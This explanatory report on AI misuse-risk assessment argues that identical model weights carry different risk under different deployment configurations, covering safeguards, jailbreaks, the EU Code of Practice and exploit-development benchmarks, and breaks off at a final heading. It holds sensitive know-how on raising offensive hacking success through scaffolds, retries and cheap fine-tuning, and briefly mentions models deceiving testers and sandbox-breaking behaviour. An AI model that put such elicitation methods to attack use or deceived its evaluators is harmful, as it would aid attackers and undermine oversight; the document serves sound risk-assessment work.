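# How deployment changes the estimated misuse risk of the same AI model

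## What a deployment configuration is and how it bears on misuse

The AI company Anthropic published Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two releases of one large language model, on September 1, 2026. They have identical weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, Fable 5.1 is open to general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can be used for protection or attack. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted get direct access to it. Anthropic has used this arrangement for three versions. It launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), its announcement of the pair that followed in November, again describes a single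 underlying model.

Misuse risk is the likelihood and severity of harm that a malicious user causes with a model. Anthropic's examples are users who get help to develop biological weapons or to compromise critical public infrastructure. The term excludes honest mistakes and harm that a model does without anyone asking for it. A deployment configuration is everything around the weights in a given release: the tools, the software that runs the model, its memory, its standing instructions, its safeguards and its permitted users. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so any difference in their misuse risk must come from their deployment configurations.

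One product name can cover several configurations. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it relaxed the life-sciences safeguards for members of one verification programme and planned to relax the cyber safeguards for members of another "in the near future", so two customers could both use Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for human review, also runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer. A risk estimate for Mythos 5.1 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which configuration it covers.

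### The parts of a configuration

An affordance is a resource or opportunity that a deployment gives the model for acting on the world, such as internet access or a place to run code. Tools are the affordances that the model calls directly. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that runs a model in a loop, passes it the results of its tool calls and manages its context. The context is the text that the model can take into account at one time. Tools and a scaffold turn a chat assistant into an agent, which can work through many steps with little human input. Memory is information that stays available to the model beyond its current context, within a long task or between sessions. It is often just a file of notes that the model writes and later reads.

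An operator is a business or developer that builds a product on the model and sets the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. In a shop's customer-service assistant, the operator and the user are different people, and the operator has strong reason to prevent misuse by the user. Someone who buys programming access to the model can be both operator and user, so a malicious person may also write the system prompt and choose the scaffold.

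A safeguard is any measure meant to stop or deter misuse. Some safeguards are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and these are present in every release of the same weights. Others surround the weights and can differ between releases, such as monitoring, account bans and classifiers, which are separate models or probes that flag or block harmful exchanges. This distinction helps resolve an inconsistency in Anthropic's system card, which in one passage describes Mythos 5.1 as relaxing certain safeguards and in another as having none. The first description fits the evidence better, because Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models do. The second probably refers to the blocking classifiers. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, but it is a separate version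 produced during training, so comparing it with Fable 5.1 would mix a change of model with a change of configuration.

A blocked request can still get an answer. When the classifiers on Fable 5 flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead. An estimator who treats each blocked request as worth nothing to the attacker will therefore slightly underestimate the risk, since the attacker still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 provides.

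How much that help matters depends on uplift, the increase in a malicious actor's chance of success over what other available means would give. In its June announcement, Anthropic described uplift as information or advice that malicious actors could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine. The definition based on chance of success is somewhat broader and suits agents better, because an agent may do only what a skilled attacker could do by hand, but so quickly and cheaply that more attacks succeed. Anthropic makes much the same point when it warns that models of this class could make cyberattacks "substantially easier and cheaper to commit".

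### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are equally capable in one sense of the word. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three senses. The paper came from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and covers how auditors should oversee systems that might cause catastrophes.

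- Absolute capabilities are all the behaviours that a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. A trained chatbot in cold storage, which nobody has loaded onto a computer, still has the absolute capability to chat.
- Contextual capabilities are the behaviours that a system could exhibit right now, with the affordances it has in its present environment. A system that knows how to browse the web lacks the contextual capability to do so while it has no internet connection.
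- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could obtain from where it stands. A model that cannot reliably add two six-digit numbers can reach the right answer if it has a browser and can open a calculator page.

A model's contextual capabilities are a subset of its reachable capabilities, which are a subset of its absolute capabilities. Giving the model more affordances expands the first two sets but not the third. Sharkey and colleagues count guardrails, tools, scaffolding and the extent of distribution among the things that determine a system's affordances. By their definitions, a vetted biologist who gets Mythos 5.1 instead of Fable 5.1 gains contextual capabilities, although the model's absolute capabilities are the same.

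For misuse, the reachable set is usually the one to estimate. A test of the bare model in a chat window measures only what the model can do there, and an attacker may use it in a different setup. The absolute set matters most if someone steals or leaks the weights, because the developer's configuration then no longer constrains anyone. It is also the hardest to establish because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, a behavioural test can show that a capability is present but cannot conclusively show that one is absent.

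The scheme needs two adjustments before it can be applied to misuse. Sharkey and colleagues mostly have in mind a system that acquires affordances for itself, but a malicious user can also supply them. If a chat assistant cannot run code, a user can copy the code it writes and run it on a private machine. This narrows the gap between a chat release and an agent release, presumably more for a skilled user than for a novice, who may not know what to do when the code fails.

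The other adjustment concerns the system prompt. Sharkey and colleagues define an AI system as the model together with its prompts and any database it retrieves documents from. They argue that a model with no particular skill in hacking might acquire some if its system prompt contains the documentation for offensive software, because language models can learn a task from material in their prompts. Identical weights are good evidence that two deployments have similar potential, but under this definition even their absolute capabilities can differ if their prompts or databases do.

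Other writers use the same terms differently, which can make risk assessments hard to compare. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, reserves "capabilities" for actions a system can take on its own with its tools, such as running code, and applies "affordances" to the system's components and design, including its memory, access controls and monitoring. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, keep the older definition of affordances but separate them from permissions, a system's authorisations to use those affordances. For example, an agent's connection to an email account is an affordance, while authorisation to send messages without a person's approval is a permission.

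That last distinction is useful but needs adjusting for misuse. Stix and colleagues were writing about loss of control, where the danger is that the AI system acts outside human direction, so requiring a person to approve each step is a real check. In misuse, the person approving the step may be the attacker. A permission protects against misuse only when someone other than the malicious user, such as the operator or the developer, controls it.

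### Three routes from configuration to risk

Changing the configuration can alter misuse risk by changing what a user can achieve with the model, how many malicious people try to misuse it, or whether something stops them.

What a user can achieve includes both how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they could do. For example, Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers around the concern that a model could find a software flaw and also perform several other tasks in an attack, from surveying the target to moving through its network. An attacker can achieve more with a configuration that lets the model carry out such a sequence than with one that only lets it explain a single step.

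Whether a safeguard stops a misuse attempt depends partly on when it acts. A refusal or a classifier acts at the moment of the request. Monitoring may act days later, after some of the attacker's requests have succeeded, and still prevent the harm if the plan needed more time. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out every universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across all types of request), so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1 at release, but a risk estimate also has to cover what happens after one appears.

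The number of malicious people who try to misuse a model depends first on who can get access to it. General release gives access to nearly everyone who might want to misuse the model. Trusted access gives vetted users a version with some safeguards relaxed. It excludes most malicious people, though a vetted organisation can still employ a dishonest person or lose control of an account.

The routes need to be assessed separately because one decision often raises risk through one route and lowers it through another. Mythos 5.1 puts fewer obstacles in the way of misuse than Fable 5.1 does, but it should also face far fewer malicious attempts. We therefore can't tell from its safeguards alone whether it is the more dangerous release. The routes also affect each other. Anthropic expects capabilities at this level to be valuable to many adversaries, including people who could profit from cyberattacks,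 and so expects them to work hard to get around the safeguards. When users can achieve more, adversaries may therefore make more attempts and be more persistent.

### Where the six features fall

The table places six features of a deployment under the three routes, based on how each feature works. The placement does not indicate how large a feature's effect is. "Monitoring" here includes classifiers and account bans.

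| Feature | What a user can achieve | Whether something stops the attempt | How many malicious people try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Let the model carry out steps as well as describe them | Leave a record of actions that a monitor can check | May attract people who want the work done for them |
| Scaffold | Keeps the model working through long tasks | Can enforce permissions, if the developer or operator runs it | Little direct effect |
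| Memory | Carries progress from one session to the next | Can spread the signs of a harmful purpose over many sessions | Little direct effect |
| System prompt | Can supply knowledge and working methods | Can tell the model what to decline | Little direct effect |
| Monitoring | Little direct effect | Blocks requests, detects patterns, closes accounts | May deter people who expect detection |
| User population | Determines the skill and resources that users bring | Makes bans harder to evade, where the developer knows who its users are | Determines how many malicious people have access |

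Most of the features appear under more than one route, so an estimator can easily count an effect twice or miss half of it. Memory, for example, helps an attacker with a long project and can also weaken any safeguard that examines one exchange at a time. Anthropic cited attacks that span many requests as one reason for keeping 30 days of traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That protection can vary between customers of the same release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an arrangement, still in private beta, in which automated monitoring runs on records that stay in the customer's own infrastructure. Eligible customers can meanwhile keep using the models with no data retention, and the 30-day rule applies to the rest.

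Misuse risk depends on users' skill as well as their number. A trained virologist may gain less than a teenager with a grudge from the same model on simple tasks, which an expert could manage unaided, but more on difficult ones, where only an expert can use the help. Vetting reduces the number of users but probably leaves a group that is more skilled on average than the general public, so each malicious person who gets through may be able to do more damage.

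Claude Security shows how the features combine. It runs on the same weights as Mythos 5.1 and reaches a wide population, since enterprise customers can use the 5.2 version without joining the cyber verification programme, according to Help Net Security. The risk is limited because the product only looks for flaws and proposes repairs. A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker who has obtained someone else's code. However, Fable 5.1 already lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, so Claude Security adds uplift only through the flaws it finds that Fable 5.1 would miss.

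## Choosing and recording the configurations to assess

An assessor first has to decide what the risk estimate covers. It could cover the model at its most capable, with the safeguards off and the best tools a malicious user could supply, or one deployment, with its actual tools, safeguards and users. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) links these options to the practices of two fields. People who work on the safety of the most advanced AI models typically look at what a model could do in any application, such as explaining how to make a bomb. Safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, so they judge a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather.

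### The case for judging the model

Configurations are easier to change than weights. A developer can add a tool or extend the memory without new training, and the old estimate then no longer describes the product people use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) see a related weakness in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. In *Regulating AI Agents*, they argue that the Act tacitly assumes that AI systems have clear boundaries at deployment and that their risks stay fairly stable afterwards. They think this may work for conventional AI but becomes brittle for agents, which act and adapt with little supervision. An estimate of the model's full potential should stay accurate for longer, provided the assessor already allowed for good tools.

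Safeguards also fail, and even a small chance of failure can account for most of the estimated risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a serious attack is 0.1% while the safeguards work and 5% while they don't, and that there is a 10% chance that they fail for the whole year. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. That is almost six times the figure for working safeguards, and about 85% of it comes from the case where they fail. An assessor who never tested the model without safeguards would have no basis for estimating the 5%.

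Finally, weights can leak, and someone with a stolen copy can run it outside the developer's configuration and retrain it to remove its refusals. A "helpful-only" version, like the one Anthropic keeps, is a reasonable stand-in for what a thief would end up with.

### The case for judging the deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued the opposite in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024. They mainly argue that a model lacks the information needed to tell misuse from legitimate use. A phishing email, for example, might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link, as ordinary emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same holds for biological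 weapons, because most questions a would-be attacker needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general.

If that is right, testing the model alone cannot show how much misuse a release will lead to. Other parts of the deployment have more information than the model does. A company that hosts the model can review hundreds of requests from one account, and an email scanner can check the link in an email.

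Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse has some use.

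The phishing example is weaker for agents than for the chat assistants of 2024. An agent that writes the emails, sets up the web page and collects the passwords can see most of the plan, so it has better grounds for refusing. But a careful attacker can still keep the incriminating steps away from the model. The argument about biology depends much less on whether the model is an agent.

Some evidence from honest users also suggests that deployment matters. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a preprint on how well agents do what small firms want, found that the choice of model mattered far less than a configuration decision that a firm had probably made without realising it. The preprint doesn't measure misuse, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for attackers. But it gives reason to doubt that a developer's tests, which specify each task precisely, predict how a product behaves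 when someone describes the job in a sentence.

### Why an assessor needs both

Assessors can judge the model with safeguards off to estimate how bad misuse could get if everything that should prevent it failed, or judge the deployment to estimate how much harm to expect from a particular release.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want an answer to the first question. They think any model can be misused, so they would have testers build the strongest attack systems they can around a model, as early warning of what adversaries will be able to do. The results would give something close to an upper bound on misuse. The disagreement is about how to respond when that bound is high. Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly strengthen defences outside the model, such as email scanners, while others would put more weight on restricting the model itself.

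An upper bound alone can't distinguish between releases. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same upper bound because they have the same weights, and it wouldn't change if Anthropic doubled or removed the safeguards on either.

An estimate for each release has a different weakness. It doesn't show how much the risk depends on the safeguards. Suppose two releases of different models each have an estimated 0.1% yearly chance of a serious attack, but the upper bound is 0.2% for one and 20% for the other. The safeguards and access limits need to halve the risk for the first release and reduce it 200-fold for the second, so an error about the safeguards would be far more dangerous for the second.

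It makes sense to start with the upper bound. If it is acceptably low, the assessor can stop there, because no deployment of those weights should be riskier. This only works if the bound assumes that anyone might have access, as they might after a leak, and if the testers made a serious effort. Even then, the bound reflects only present evidence, since a test can't prove that a capability is absent and better tools may appear later.

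Who did the testing also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers have little incentive to build the most powerful attack system they can. If it works, they may be unable to prevent the misuse and would have to admit to knowingly releasing a model that can be used for attacks. Other things being equal, an upper bound from an independent tester therefore deserves somewhat more trust than one from the developer.

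### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union asks the largest developers for both kinds of judgment. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission published it on July 10, 2025, and has confirmed that it is adequate for that purpose. Its list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

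That chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Although the code is voluntary, the law behind it is binding. On August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, including some about safety, external testing and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

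The text of the chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, treats "systemic risks" as the object of assessment. These include large-scale cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Appendix 1.3.3 lists thirteen sources of risk outside the model's capabilities and tendencies. Grouped by subject, they are:

- **What the model can act with:** access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability; the level of human oversight; and interactions with other AI systems.
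- **How protection might fail:** vulnerability to the removal of guardrails; vulnerability to theft or leakage of the model; poor infrastructure security; and a lack of explainability or transparency.
- **How the model reaches people:** the release and distribution strategy; the number of business users and end users; and uses that do not suit the model.
- **The surrounding world:** the balance between attack and defence, including how many malicious actors there are and how able and motivated they are; and the vulnerability of whatever the model might affect.

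This is a good checklist for an assessor, but it omits memory and the system prompt. The list is explicitly open-ended, though, and another part of the code requires signatories to provide the system prompt. Unlike the other entries, those about the surrounding world are largely the same for every release of a model, so they belong in the threat scenario (the actor, goal and sequence of steps that the estimate is about).

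Under Measure 4.1, signatories use risk tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must define these tiers by model capabilities and "may additionally incorporate" the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable metrics. Since the code lists capabilities separately from affordances, tiers that use capabilities alone would presumably put Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at the same level. Such a tier indicates how much protection a model needs, not the risk of a particular release. Deployment matters when the signatory justifies the remaining risk as acceptable, which requires a safety margin for, among other things, weak testing and the possibility that people get around the safeguards.

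By contrast, a ban in the EU's AI Act, in effect since December 2, 2026, covers certain AI systems that generate sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a provider breaks the ban if such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly produces it without significant technical modification and lacks adequate safeguards. Capability alone does not trigger the ban, so it could apply to one image generator and not to another with identical weights.

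**Measures 7.1 and 7.3** cover the report that a signatory must give the AI Office before it puts a model on the market. Measure 7.1 requires a description of each version of the model, including how the versions differ in safeguards and in risk. Samwald and colleagues count versions with different tools or different safeguards as versions of the same model. Measure 7.3 requires estimates of the risk and a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and "with the model fully elicited", meaning that testers have drawn out its best performance. This comes close to the pair of judgments described above, because a model that still refuses harmful requests is hardly fully elicited, although the code does not call the second case "safeguards off". Signatories must also explain their assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into products.

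These duties give outside assessors only limited help. Signatories send the full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The chapter also applies only to model providers, so it places no duty on a company that builds a product on someone else's model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and the organisations that deploy the systems. Outside assessors will often have to work out the configuration from product documentation and direct testing.

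### A one-page configuration record

A written record of each configuration prevents two people from using the same product name for different configurations. The example below covers two invented products that run on the same weights.

| Field | Chat product | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Tools and permissions** | Web search and file upload. The model cannot run code or change anything outside the chat. | Runs commands, edits files and uses the internet on the user's computer. The user approves actions and can switch approval off. |
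| **Scaffold and compute budget** | The developer runs it. Ten tool calls per reply, with a daily message limit. | The user runs it and can modify it. Up to eight hours per task, with several copies at once. The user sets the spending limit. |
| **Memory and data retention** | The model keeps notes on the user between chats. The developer keeps conversations for 30 days. | The model keeps notes in a project file that the user can edit. The developer keeps traffic for 30 days. |
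| **System prompt and who controls it** | The developer writes it. Users can add preferences but cannot replace it. | The developer supplies a default, which the user can replace. |
| **Safeguards** | Trained refusal, classifiers on requests and replies, account monitoring, bans. | The same, but the developer sees only traffic to and from the model, and not everything that happens on the user's computer. |
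| **Users** | Anyone with an email address. About 20 million people, with no identity check. | Anyone with a payment card. About 300,000 people, mostly programmers. |
| **Threat scenario** | A criminal with modest programming skill tries to break into a mid-sized company's network and extort money. | The same. |

The record should also carry a date and the exact model version. A few habits make it more useful:

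- Write down who controls each entry, including who gives any approval that the agent needs.
- Split the record when an entry needs the word "or". If some customers of the coding agent have no data retention, they have a different configuration, and it needs its own page.
- Write "unknown" where the documentation is silent, and assume the most permissive plausible value until someone checks.
- Keep the threat scenario the same when comparing configurations. A chat product judged on biology and an agent judged on hacking do not tell us anything about the effect of deployment.

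The estimated risk of a single release decision can depend on the misuse scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis they helped write of the additional risk from releasing models openly. It found low risk for automated discovery of software flaws but substantial risk for intimate images made without consent. The finding on software flaws dates from 2024 or earlier and may well not hold for current models, but the reason for assessing the scenarios separately still applies.

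The two products above differ in nearly every field. If the agent is more useful to the criminal, the comparison won't show whether the tools, the longer running time or the editable system prompt made the difference. Finding that out requires records that differ in one field at a time.

### Limiting the number of combinations

Evaluators can rarely test every combination. Three sets of tools, two scaffolds, two memory settings, three system prompt arrangements, three levels of safeguards and two groups of users make 216 configurations, and testing each one under four threat scenarios would require 864 assessments.

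Most of these do not exist, so the assessor can begin with the configurations that the developer offers and those that users could readily build. The assessor can then look for configurations that cover others. Configuration A covers configuration B if, on every line of the record that affects an attempt, A gives a malicious user at least as much as B does. The result of testing A is then an upper limit for B. For example, someone with programming access to the model can usually write their own system prompt and rebuild the coding agent. If the safeguards are the same, a test of programming access with a scaffold at least as good as the product's covers both.

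If one configuration has more tools and another has less monitoring, finding that one has an acceptable risk does not show that the other does. The assessor can test both, or test an artificial configuration that combines the most permissive settings from each. If the artificial configuration has an acceptable risk, the real ones need no separate tests. If it doesn't, the high risk may come from a combination of settings that nobody offers, so the assessor should test the real configurations separately.

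The Code of Practice has a similar shortcut for whole models, which works as a check on the grouping. Under Appendix 2, Samwald and colleagues let a signatory treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than one that it has already assessed if three conditions hold:

1. The signatory does not foresee any materially different risk scenario.
2. The model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
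3. No known difference in capabilities, affordances, safeguards or other characteristics could be expected to increase the risk materially.

When configurations have the same weights, the third condition matters most. It should cover differences such as an extra tool or a shorter retention period.

Suppose a developer offers free chat, paid chat, business chat without data retention, a coding agent, API access, and a version for vetted security researchers with relaxed safeguards. The assessor could test the three chat products as one configuration that combines the paid product's tools with the business product's lack of data retention. A test of API access could also cover the coding agent. The researchers' version needs its own test because its safeguards differ. Including the upper-bound test, the assessor would run four tests per threat scenario instead of seven.

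The assessor should choose the riskiest configuration in a group separately for each scenario, because it can differ between scenarios. A lack of data retention probably matters most for a project that takes months, while tools matter most for an attack the model can carry out itself.

Configurations should be grouped without regard to their number of users. Testing the worst configuration in a group gives an upper bound on what one malicious user could achieve with the others, but it doesn't measure how many malicious users each release has. Each release therefore still needs its own estimate of who will use it.

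Grouping also assumes that more permissive entries never make the model less useful to an attacker. This is not always true, because a long system prompt or a large set of tools can distract a model and lower its performance. The assessor can check the assumption with little effort by testing one or two of the supposedly milder configurations in each group. If one of them poses more risk than the most permissive one, the assessor needs to redraw the group.

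## Measuring what tools and scaffolding add

The chat product and the coding agent in the configuration record differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which feature helps a criminal most. Measuring each feature's effect separately is useful because a developer can remove a tool or shorten a run without changing the rest.

### Setting up the comparison

In the basic experiment, testers run the same model weights twice on the same tasks and change one thing between runs. They might add a web browser, a place to run code, or a scaffold feature such as an automatic prompt to keep going, or they might increase the computing budget. The starting information, scoring rule and safeguards should stay the same. Testers usually switch the safeguards off, because otherwise a classifier could block more of the runs that use a new tool and lower the score for that reason alone.

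Testing one change at a time can miss a large effect, because the effect of a tool often depends on the scaffold it is used with. In a hypothetical example, a model completes 10% of tasks on its own, 12% with a tool for running code, 13% with a scaffold that lets it work in a loop, and 45% with both. Adding the two separate gains would predict only 15%, but running code helps much more when the model can look at the output and try again. After testing each change alone, testers should test the combinations that a real product or a capable attacker would use.

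Comparisons between configurations also need enough runs. Two configurations with the same true success rate of 50%, each run once on 40 tasks, can differ by 20 percentage points by chance. Repeating the runs and comparing results task by task reduces the effect of chance.

The budget can be a number of steps, a length of time or an amount of money. Lee and Brumley (2026) allowed 300 turns per run in *ExploitBench*, which tests how far AI agents can get in turning known software flaws into working attacks. A turn is one round of thinking plus one tool call. They argue that a time limit penalises a model whose provider is slow that day, and that a cost limit penalises an expensive model. A turn limit makes sense for comparing models, but a misuse estimate also needs the time and cost of each run, because a criminal has limited money and perhaps only days before the victim repairs the flaw.

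The hardest choice is the baseline. A chat model without tools scores zero on any task that requires it to act, although a skilled user could carry out the steps by hand. Comparing an agent with an unaided chat model therefore overstates what tools add. A better baseline is a person who has the skills described in the threat scenario and uses the chat product. Trials with people are slow and expensive, and none of the experiments described below includes a person.

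### Success, labour and action

Tools and scaffolding can have three effects, and a single score usually captures only one of them.

- **Higher success.** More attempts reach the goal within the budget. Testers measure this as a success rate.
- **Less human labour per attempt.** Testers can record the minutes a person spends and how often that person has to step in. This matters even if the success rate stays flat, because an attacker who spends a tenth of the time on each attempt can make ten times as many.
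- **A move from giving information to taking actions.** Testers can go through the steps of the threat scenario and write down who performs each one, the person or the model.

Having the model act probably matters most for novices. If estimators measured the success rate with novices, they should avoid counting this benefit twice, because the rate already includes much of it.

### How hard testers should try

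Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code of Practice sets a standard for elicitation. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques that minimise under-elicitation, which means getting less out of a model than it can do, and that minimise the risk of the model deceiving its testers. The appendix mentions adjusting the computing power used during the test, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, as well as prompt engineering and further training. At a minimum, signatories must match two things:

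1. the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario;
2. the expected context of use, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. This covers products that the signatory plans or is considering. It also covers products built on similar models, if the signatory knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

The two requirements can lead to different tests. A developer may plan a chat product with web search, while a criminal group with API access would build its own scaffold and add specialist tools. Further training has to be treated separately because it changes the model's weights. It belongs in the upper bound and in the assessment of any release that lets customers train the model.

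Data on which tools people use can help establish the expected context. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Stein distinguishes perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the model. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the period, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads. A test that gives an agent only search and file reading therefore poorly reflects how people now use agents.

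Stein measured use by downloads, which may differ from how often agents call a tool. The study could only cover public tools, so it would miss an attacker's private ones. Such tools are probably getting easier to make. AI coding agents helped write 62% of the new tool servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

### What a scaffold adds

The best evidence on what scaffolds add when a model's weights are fixed comes from ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets the vulnerable software and the patch that repairs it, and must build an attack. Automatic checks award up to 16 capability flags in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

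Lee and Brumley ran nine models three times on each flaw, with and without coaching. In the coached runs, the scaffold prompted the model to submit its work after 50 turns without a submission, to wrap up after using 75% of its turns, and to continue if it stopped early. The table shows results for six of the models. "Partial control" is the middle tier, where the model can manipulate memory only inside V8's protective sandbox.

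| Model | Flaws with partial control, plain | Flaws with partial control, coached | Flaws with full code execution, plain | Flaws with full code execution, coached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 | 18 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

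The same coaching helped GPT-5.5 a great deal and halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's result. Some of Gemini's fall was probably due to a technical fault, because its coached runs had about three times as many connection failures that ended a run early. Even so, an assessor can't assume that the gain measured from a scaffold on one model will apply to another.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the same tests, pooled the plain and coached runs of Mythos Preview and counted full code execution on 21 flaws. The plain runs achieved it on 18 flaws and the coached runs on 16, so 13 flaws were exploited in both, five only in the plain runs and three only in the coached runs. The extra attempts seem to have contributed more to the pooled total than the coaching did.

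Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding scaffold. The model gained partial control on 20 flaws and full code execution on one, at an average cost of $10 per run, compared with $51 in the plain scaffold. Counting the cost of all runs, each flaw with partial control cost nearly $500 with the plain scaffold and about $60 with Codex. Lee and Brumley conclude that the vendor's scaffold mostly saves money and time and adds little capability. The eightfold saving could by itself matter a lot for misuse, since it lets an attacker with a fixed budget try many more targets.

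None of this measures the effect of tools, because even the plain runs let the model execute commands, edit files and test its attacks. Those runs already resemble a coding agent more than a chat assistant.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench with safeguards off, running five trials per flaw in each condition. The model averaged 11.80 flags in a single uninterrupted attempt and 12.61 when the harness prompted it to continue after it had stopped early, an increase of about 7%. The prompts can only help in runs where the model stops before its budget runs out, so the small gain may mean that it seldom stopped early.

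An average number of flags is also hard to translate into risk, because reaching the faulty code counts as much as taking control of the program. The number of full exploits would be more informative, but Anthropic reports it for both conditions together, as 222 out of 410 runs, so we can't tell whether the prompts led to any additional full exploits.

### What a larger budget adds

Extra time helps some models far more than others. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 898 known vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. For each one, the agent received an input that triggers the flaw and had to develop it into a working exploit. With two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. When both models had six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes,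 while Mythos Preview kept finding exploits well past two hours and had not clearly levelled off by the end.

The seven models that Wang and colleagues tested for two hours solved 190 different tasks between them. Adding the six-hour runs raised the total to 239. The models may have solved some of the 49 additional tasks because they had a second attempt rather than because they had more time.

Anthropic reports results for Mythos 5.1 with time budgets of two and six hours, on an 869-task version of the benchmark. Testing at two budgets is good practice because it shows whether the score is still rising between them. If it is, the lower figure understates what a patient attacker could achieve, and the higher one may too.

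A small budget can also go a long way if the attacker uses it to improve the agent. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested this with an openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high school students. The unmodified agent had a 58% success rate on its first attempt. They tried five improvements:

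- repeating the attempt;
- allowing more rounds of interaction within an attempt;
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure;
- having the model redesign its own workflow;
- training the model on its successful runs.

Only the last of these changes the weights. Eight hours on one high-end graphics chip, costing less than $36, raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the starting point, to above 0.8. Rewriting the instructions worked best.

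The headline gain compares several attempts with one. Wei and colleagues measure repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds in c out of n runs, the estimate for a task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 3 successes in 12 runs, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@5 is 0.84, although the model is no better at any single attempt.

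Repeated attempts help an attacker only when failures do the attacker no harm and success is easy to recognise. An attacker can retry indefinitely against a copy of a program on their own computer, but not against a login page that locks accounts after several failures. The threat scenario therefore determines whether the assessor should use the result for a single attempt or for several.

The 40% figure comes from an old model and easy tasks, so it should not be applied to current systems. Wei and colleagues' advice on method is more applicable. They recommend that testers keep increasing the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and that testers show it has stopped.

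### Evidence from a product and an attack

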